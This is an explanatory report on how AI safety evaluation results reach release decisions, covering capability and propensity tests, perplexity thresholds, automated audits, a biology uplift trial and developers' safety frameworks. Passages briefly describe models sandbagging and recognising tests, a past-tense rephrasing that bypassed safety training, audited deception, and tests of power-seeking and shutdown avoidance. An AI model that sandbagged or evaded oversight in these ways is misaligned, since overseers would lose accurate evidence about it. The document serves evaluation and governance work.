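# How AI safety evaluation results reach deployment decisions, and how quickly they are used

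## What safety evaluations are and how their results reach a decision

A safety evaluation is a structured test for ways an AI model could cause harm. Most of the models tested are general-purpose ones, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, which have more uses than anyone can list in advance. The companies that build them run safety evaluations before release and often afterwards, and outside groups and governments run their own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which over 100 experts contributed, says that companies and governments "partially rely" on such tests when they make decisions about releases. Other factors also affect these decisions. For example, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

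This report uses *signal* to mean any result or observation about a model's safety that could change a decision. Signals include test scores, a tester's remark that a model behaved oddly, and a model's dangerous behavior during training. They also include near-misses, even though these have no score. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies defined a "near-miss" as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

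### Three kinds of evaluation

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do at its best. If the model is an office assistant with access to the staff's email, testers might ask it for a scam email aimed at the finance department, let it try many times and give it any tool that helps. A *propensity evaluation* tests what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything improper. Testers might tell the same assistant only to tidy the calendar, then check whether it also sends messages in the manager's name. A *safeguard evaluation* tests whether the protections around the model stop misuse. A tester might play a dishonest employee who disguises a request for the scam email.

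According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a successful demonstration that a system can do a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it. A capable system can also produce poor results because of its biases. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is very good at matching staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. Its schedules are unfair or inefficient, and more skill would not fix them.

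Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also argue that capabilities and propensities need different mathematics. In the standard model of a capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how steeply the chance rises, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. More ability always raises the chance of success, but a model can have too little or too much of a tendency such as caution. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best, but an overly cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third. The researchers therefore model success by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)), with a scaling factor in front. Here θ is the strength of the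 tendency, and success is likely only when it lies between the lower limit L and the upper limit U.

A company can set a cut-off for hacking ability and test whether a model exceeds it. A single cut-off also works for tendencies like deceiving users, where less is better. It doesn't work for caution, because a model can be too cautious or not cautious enough.

Results from safeguard tests hold only for the tricks that testers tried. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past a model's safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

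### Who tests and who decides

Developers are the companies that train the models, and they usually decide whether to release them. Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test developers' models. Among them, METR is known for measuring how much models can do on their own, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for serious risks. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees how developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. Deployers are organisations that use another company's model, such as a bank that answers customers with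 one.

### Frameworks, thresholds and forms of release

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking evaluation results to required safeguards and release decisions. Most frameworks contain *thresholds*, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. A typical threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This example comes from *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

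METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of them, so the other three had no such threshold for a test result to cross. Nine frameworks contained conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Most of these commitments are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

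A *system card* is the document in which a developer publishes results of its pre-release tests, along with basic facts about the model's training and limitations.

Companies rarely release a model to everyone at once. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the most advanced systems are often used internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this than about public launches. *Staged release* means giving a few users access first and widening it as evidence comes in. The first users may be trusted partners or red-teamers, who attack the model to find its weak points. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that being able to change a deployment quickly helps against risks that grow gradually,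 but much less against sudden, severe harm.

### The path of a result

In a hypothetical example, a developer's testers give a new, nearly finished model twenty attempts to break into a practice computer network. It succeeds three times.

The first step is to run the test. For a model close to a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 guide puts this at a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, or longer if the early findings need a closer look. The test can also miss a dangerous capability. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their true ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers may also evaluate the model without tools that customers will have, such as web browsing and the ability to run code.

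Next, someone has to interpret three successes in twenty attempts. The model may be close to being able to attack real networks, or it may have found the same well-known flaw in one practice machine three times. A reader could tell which from the testers' logs, but not from the 15% figure alone. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a single combined safety score hides the reason a system received it.

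A headline figure can leave out important results. CAISSI and the company Scale AI developed a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 models, which were generally right about half the time, with the best at about 67%. Scale's research lead was most surprised that models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous. The accuracy figures reflect the models' capability but don't reveal this weakness in their safeguards.

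The third step is to pass the result to people with the authority to act. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may separate those who test from those who decide, so that testers can judge a model without direct pressure from the project. The decision-makers then depend on somebody else's summary. If the summary in the invented case reads only "below threshold", it leaves out the three break-ins. Companies can at least specify in advance who receives the results. Under Amazon's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), any result above a threshold goes to named senior recipients, including the chief security officer.

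*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for better reporting, asks evaluators to state which decision a result informs and which outcomes would trigger which actions. Not every test needs to be able to stop a launch. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a debugging test used mainly to help engineers repair a weakness in a coding agent. It also observes that each additional evaluation makes the whole set harder to interpret, so a company can unintentionally obscure an important result among minor ones.

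The Associated Press reported in November 2026 (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026) that officials at CAISSI, a government testing centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

The fourth step is the decision. According to Ziosi and colleagues, standard risk management prescribes that the company first compare the risk with criteria it chose beforehand. If the risk is too high, the company adds protections and assesses the model again, and it repeats this until the risk is acceptable. Each round takes time, and the company considers release only after the last one.

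Practice is less settled than that order suggests. The people who decide typically also have to balance the company's other priorities, which can outweigh an evaluation result. There is also no agreed way to combine different risks, and Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. According to Bengio and colleagues, no established mechanism exists for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

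Then the company has to carry out the decision. Suppose it chooses to add a filter against hacking requests and to release the model to a few security firms first. Engineers must build the filter, and testers must check that it works on the version customers will get. If the launch date does not move, the company may cut that check short. The company's own staff may already be using the model, and restricting public access would not prevent harm inside the company. Changes are harder to make after release because they disrupt the work of people who depend on the model.

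In the last step, the developer publishes some of the results. The system card might give the 15% figure, or only the conclusion that the model stayed below the threshold. Developers keep much of what they learn from internal tests private, and some of it is commercially sensitive. This affects deployers most. A bank choosing a model may have little information besides the system card, so it can't consider anything left out at this step or an earlier one. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluations today mostly serve developers and product teams rather than the people and institutions closest to deployment.

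### Accuracy, timing and action

People who argue about safety evaluations often treat three separate questions as one: whether a test is accurate, whether its result arrives in time, and whether anyone acts on it.

There is good reason to doubt the accuracy of safety evaluations. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that were given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Even an accurate result can't inform a launch decision if it arrives after the launch or never reaches anyone with the power to act on it.

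Developers can also act well on inconclusive test results. In 2025, several developers found that their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These results came early enough to affect the release decision, and the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

The rest of this report is mainly about when and how people act on evaluation results. It covers the accuracy of a test mostly where doubts about the test affect whether or when people act on its results.

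## How quickly different tests give results, and how much they show

A test's *speed* is the time from starting it to having a usable result. Its *granularity* is how finely the result separates cases. A single pass or fail is coarse, a pass rate for each kind of task is finer, and a record of every action the model took is finer still.

Some quick tests show much more than others. While a model is still in training, its developer can measure how well it predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes this as the company's main way of tracking progress in the first phase of training. The result comes quickly, but it is one number for everything the model can do. The developer could also have a second model hold a thousand simulated conversations with the first, which can also be quick and produces a thousand transcripts to examine.

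Slow tests also differ in how much they show. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial whose main result was only whether each participant finished a set of tasks. The researchers also recorded how far each participant got, and those records revealed differences that the main result missed.

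Results that look precise can also be coarse. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, which left little evidence of the limits of its abilities. A company with a threshold at 24 hours could not have determined from this result whether the model had crossed it.

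Test results may also reach outsiders some time after the test ends. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI published its findings on 27 August, after it had already launched a newer model, GPT-5.

Monitoring after release draws on far more data than any earlier test. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

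| Test | Time to a usable result | What the result separates |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how well the model predicts text) | Short; the developer can repeat it throughout training, and OpenAI has tracked it for years | One number for the whole model |
| Automated benchmarks on checkpoints (copies saved during training) | The running time of the tasks, plus scoring | A score for each set of tasks, sometimes with a wide margin, as in the METR estimate that Lee discusses |
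| Automated behavioural audits, such as Anthropic's Petri and Bloom | The running time of the simulated conversations, plus checking | A score or rate for each behaviour, with transcripts |
| Expert red-teaming | The experts' working time; the Frontier Model Forum's guide allows a few days to a couple of weeks for assessing a model near a threshold | Individual attacks that worked, but usually no rate |
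| Controlled trials with human participants | Eight weeks of sessions and about 34 weeks from first session to publication, for the trial by Hong and colleagues | A difference between groups, and a record of each step if the researchers keep one |
| Monitoring after release | Starts with the first users and continues; rare failures may need millions of uses to appear | Records of real use, at the scale that Jones and colleagues describe |

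Only the trial's figures are measured durations. The Forum's range covers a whole assessment, of which red-teaming is one part, and the other entries are inferred from the work each test involves. The order of the tests by speed can vary, since a benchmark of long software tasks can take longer than an afternoon of red-teaming.

### Perplexity

Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to everything that could come next. To measure perplexity, testers take text that the model did not train on and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came. They then average the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

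log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and q₁ is the probability the model gave the first one. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gave the two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The average negative log probability is log 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

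Pachocki's essay gives OpenAI's own log-perplexity scores for its models on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model scored about 0.76, less than a quarter of a point below GPT-3.5, and began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

Developers can measure perplexity before they adapt a model for users, early enough to affect training as well as release. Perplexity also stays usable across generations of models, unlike many benchmarks. Pachocki notes that running GPT-2 on most modern benchmarks would make little sense, and that models had largely mastered the older benchmarks by the time of GPT-4.

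The main weakness of log-perplexity as a measure is that nobody knows which abilities a given score implies. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A developer whose model reaches 0.69 therefore has a reason to test more, but little guidance on what to test for.

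Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the less accurate of two models can get the better score if it is more confident. In a simple example, two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so it gets all ten right, with a log-perplexity of 0.51. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and 10% on the last, so it gets one wrong, but its log-perplexity is 0.24, which is lower and therefore better.

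### The proposal to base thresholds on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set capability thresholds for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". Developers would need to show sufficient safeguards before going past each threshold. The criteria for passing the first would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

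Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes the proposal as building on Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November. Rosario (2026) noted at the time, in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. Altman and Brockman don't give a number either.

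*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi, collected reactions from METR staff, some of whom welcomed the idea. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus was unsure that it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than the computing power used in training. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a limit on computing power would miss some of their progress.

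Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and perplexity depends on the average surprise per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 80 units. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the models average 0.80 and 1.00 units per token. The companies also train on different data, and a model trained heavily on code will do well on a test made of code. OpenAI's published scores come from its private code, so people without access to it can't check them.

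The tokenizer problem looks solvable. As thezvi reports, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores were comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use its test text. For other companies, Suleyman suggested dividing the total surprise by the text's size in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. That wouldn't remove the effect of different training data, and the companies would still have to agree on a test text that favours none of them and that none of them has trained on.

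Reasoning models raise an objection to perplexity limits that is harder to answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and Pachocki concedes that this greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. By Lee's figures, METR's estimate of the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could complete rose over the same period from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Those estimates are noisy, and a change of tokenizer after GPT-4 may hide some progress in perplexity. But noise is unlikely to explain a ninetyfold increase, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of it.

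OpenAI has proposed using other evaluations as well, which partly meets this objection. But the proposal doesn't specify what should happen if perplexity is below its limit while another test gives alarming results. OpenAI's case for perplexity is stronger for the newest models than for those from 2023 to 2025, because thezvi also finds that the scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Setting the later thresholds would be difficult too. No model can reach a log-perplexity of 0, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects that as models approach the lowest possible score, smaller improvements will come with larger jumps in ability. With evenly spaced thresholds, models would then gain more and more ability between one check and the next.

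### Automated behavioural audits

An automated behavioural audit uses AI models to test how another model behaves. Anthropic's Petri is suited to a broad search for problems. An auditor model plays the user in simulated conversations, and a judge model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Bloom, also from Anthropic, is suited to teams that already have a particular concern. It takes a description of one behaviour, generates scenarios that might elicit it and measures how often it appears.

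These audits give more detailed results than perplexity, which helps developers make decisions. If an audit finds that a model deceives users in 2% of conversations, developers can read those conversations. They may find that every case involved a customer asking for a refund, which suggests a specific repair. A log-perplexity of 0.76 doesn't show them which behavior to repair.

A company can rerun an automated audit after every change to a model, which would be impractical with a panel of experts. But the model that judges the transcripts can miss a subtle lie or mistake a joke for one, so people still need to check a sample of them. The results also depend on how realistic the scenarios are and on whether the audited model recognises that it is being tested.

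Expert red-teamers can notice a weakness that nobody thought to test for in an audit. If a chemist gets a model to explain a dangerous procedure, the developer has a working attack and a full record of it, but still doesn't know how many users would find it. An audit can help estimate that by trying hundreds of variations on the chemist's approach.

### A slow test: novices in a biology laboratory

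Tests that ask a model questions can't establish whether its answers help a person carry out a physical task. To test this, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised controlled trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

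The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

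Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not show whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, much higher than the rates they saw. They calculated that, at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

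The more detailed records suggested that AI helped somewhat. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They pooled the tasks after seeing how few people had finished, so this estimate is weaker evidence than one from a planned analysis.

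Hong and colleagues published the trial on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. GPT-5 was added to the trial on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so most of the work relied on older models. By publication, the companies had already replaced all the models tested. GPT-5.2 had been out for about two months, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month. Developers may have learned the result earlier, because the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board.

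Some details of the trial may stay useful for longer than its main result. The AI group easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Testers can check much more quickly whether a new model still makes those mistakes than they can repeat the trial. Hong and colleagues mention a newer system, trained for biology, that makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences. If general models have improved in the same way, the 2025 result would understate how much they help.

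### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a team sends a model 10,000 test prompts and finds no failures. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for 10,000 prompts to miss it. If the model fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

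(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 10,000 clean prompts, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people use the model 10 million times, that result is consistent with up to about 3,000 failures. The true number may be far smaller, but the test can't show that. The team would need about 30 million clean prompts to bring the bound down to one failure in 10 million uses.

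Small tests are also imprecise when they do find failures. In the earlier hypothetical example, a model broke into a practice network in three of twenty attempts, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3% to 38%.

Whether 3,000 failures would be acceptable depends on how much harm each could do. A company could accept 3,000 rude replies, but not 3,000 working recipes for a nerve agent. A test that finds no failures can therefore justify a release when the possible harm is minor, yet be nearly useless when it is severe.

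The 3/n bound also depends on assumptions that real tests often break:

- The trials must be independent. If the 10,000 prompts are rewordings of 50 scenarios, and the model behaves the same way in each version of a scenario, the team really has 50 trials and a bound of 6%.
- The test must catch every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles.
- The test prompts must resemble real use. This is the hardest to check, because users find purposes that testers didn't think of, and attackers look for exactly the prompts that the testers left out.

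### Forecasting rare behaviours

A developer can't send a model 30 million prompts for every risk, but Jones and colleagues found a way to get more information from each prompt. A normal test records only whether the model failed, but a prompt that the model refuses once might still get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each prompt was to produce the harmful behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*.

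Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the researchers found that these grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, their method assumes that

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. They estimated the constants from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and then extended the curve to larger numbers.

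Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest prompt produces the harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the tenth riskiest once in 1,000. A team that tries each prompt once will probably see no failures. The negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities are 4.6 and 6.9, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the riskiest prompt's figure by 1.5. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 prompts therefore lowers it from 4.6 to about 2.05. The team should expect the riskiest of 100,000 prompts to produce the harmful answer about 13% of the time.

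Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had an AI model write 100,000 prompts. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous, because they give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

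Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence because that takes little computation, although real attackers would accept any wording that worked. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time. This accuracy is useful for deciding what to investigate further, but it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

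The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts gets a harmful answer. This chance can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to work. If 50,000 prompts each have a one in 10,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

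The method worked for tendencies as well as misuse. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many sets of background instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which some answers involved gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when the test had found no set of instructions that made the bad answer the more likely one. Those are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

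Like the 3/n bound, the method assumes that test prompts come from the same mix as real ones, so it can't account for attackers who change their approach after studying the model. The experiments also covered only deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would mean extending the curve by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method would work at that scale, but they did not test this.

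The paper also suggests using the method after release. A company could measure elicitation probabilities on recent real prompts and forecast how much longer it can run the model at low risk. The forecasts would then be based on what users actually ask, and the company could update them as those requests change.

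## How developers turn results into release decisions

A *decision rule* turns a test result into an action, such as releasing a model, limiting access to it, delaying it or withdrawing it. Safety tests often leave a company unsure whether a model is dangerous, so a useful rule has to cover unclear results too.

Take again the hypothetical model that broke into a practice network in three of twenty attempts. Its success rate was 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. Suppose the developer's threshold is a success rate of 25%. What happens next depends on the rule:

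- *Act on proof of danger.* The developer adds safeguards only if the whole interval lies above 25%. Most of it lies below, so the company releases the model as it is.
- *Act on doubt.* The developer adds safeguards unless it can rule out a rate above 25%. The interval reaches 38%, so the company adds a filter against hacking requests and then releases the model.
- *Release on evidence of safety.* The developer must also have good evidence that the model is safe enough with the filter in place. The company holds the model back until testers have attacked the filter and found that it works.

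These rules give companies different reasons to test. A company that acts only on proof of danger will rarely have to act if it tests very little. More testing can help a company that acts on doubt. For example, if the model succeeded in 30 of 200 attempts, the rate would still be 15%, but the interval would narrow to about 10% to 21%. The company could then rule out a rate above 25% and release the model without the filter.

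The rules also lead to different mistakes. A company that waits for proof of danger can release a dangerous model, while one that acts on doubt can add filters to a harmless model that block legitimate work. Requiring evidence of safety can delay a useful model for months, and since no test removes all doubt, the company still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability.

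| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help once it has the tools |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
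| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

When a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. High cybersecurity capability also calls for protections against the model's own misbehaviour before the company uses the model internally on a large scale. High self-improvement capability requires only tighter security. When a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

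OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests agents that are much more capable than earlier ones, even if only its own staff will use them. It tests existing models when it changes the conditions of their release, for example by letting customers train them further. Testers use the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to make it do more.

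OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff send the scores to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached one of these levels, or ask for slower, more detailed work, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial. The scores don't bind the group, which also considers other evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

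If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on its safeguards. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, request more tests or recommend stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

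OpenAI's framework combines all three rules. Its High and Critical thresholds describe what a model can do, so on a literal reading the company acts on proof of danger. However, OpenAI also starts to prepare safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. If a model may be hiding its abilities, the company can act on doubt by basing its decision on a cautious upper estimate of them. Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI can release it only when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which requires evidence of safety.

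OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not quantify "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises the new version for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But it also points out that OpenAI set no level of assurance for its safeguards, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Anthropic's framework and its pledge to pause

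Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Under the versions in force in 2025, if Anthropic couldn't make a good case that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply stricter safeguards. If it couldn't provide those safeguards, it had to hold the model back and, if necessary, pause training. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions.

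Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on publishing Risk Reports about Anthropic's models and Frontier Safety Roadmaps that describe its planned safety work.

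Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because its rivals would carry on, the least careful of them would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is reasonable if rivals would carry on. But the new condition does not require Anthropic to pause when the race is close, which is when a company has the most reason to cut corners. Outsiders would also struggle to check a company's estimate of its own lead.

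The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. They called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks in general. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its change.

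OpenAI's framework has had a related exception since 2025. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its requirements in response to a rival, but several companies with the same exception could still lower theirs in turn.

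### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the 2025 versions, the company sets alert thresholds on its tests to get a warning before a model reaches one of these levels. This gives the company time to prepare safeguards, provided the model doesn't improve too much between rounds of tests.

Before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level, staff write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. One of the company's governance bodies then decides whether the argument is good enough. On paper, release therefore requires evidence of safety. The commitment to stop is weaker, because the company may pause deployment or development after a warning but doesn't have to.

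The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending the framework to manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment. The institute also found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

### Stronger safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it had not used for any earlier model. It added them because it could not rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could give such help. The safeguards included programs that screened conversations for help with these weapons, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model.

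OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but still treated it as High in that category. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had already described plans in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

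Both companies added protections without being sure they were needed. This caused little disruption because the protections covered a narrow range of topics, such as making a virus, that most customers never ask about. The companies could also still launch their products. Acting without being sure would have been much more disruptive if their only option had been to cancel the release.

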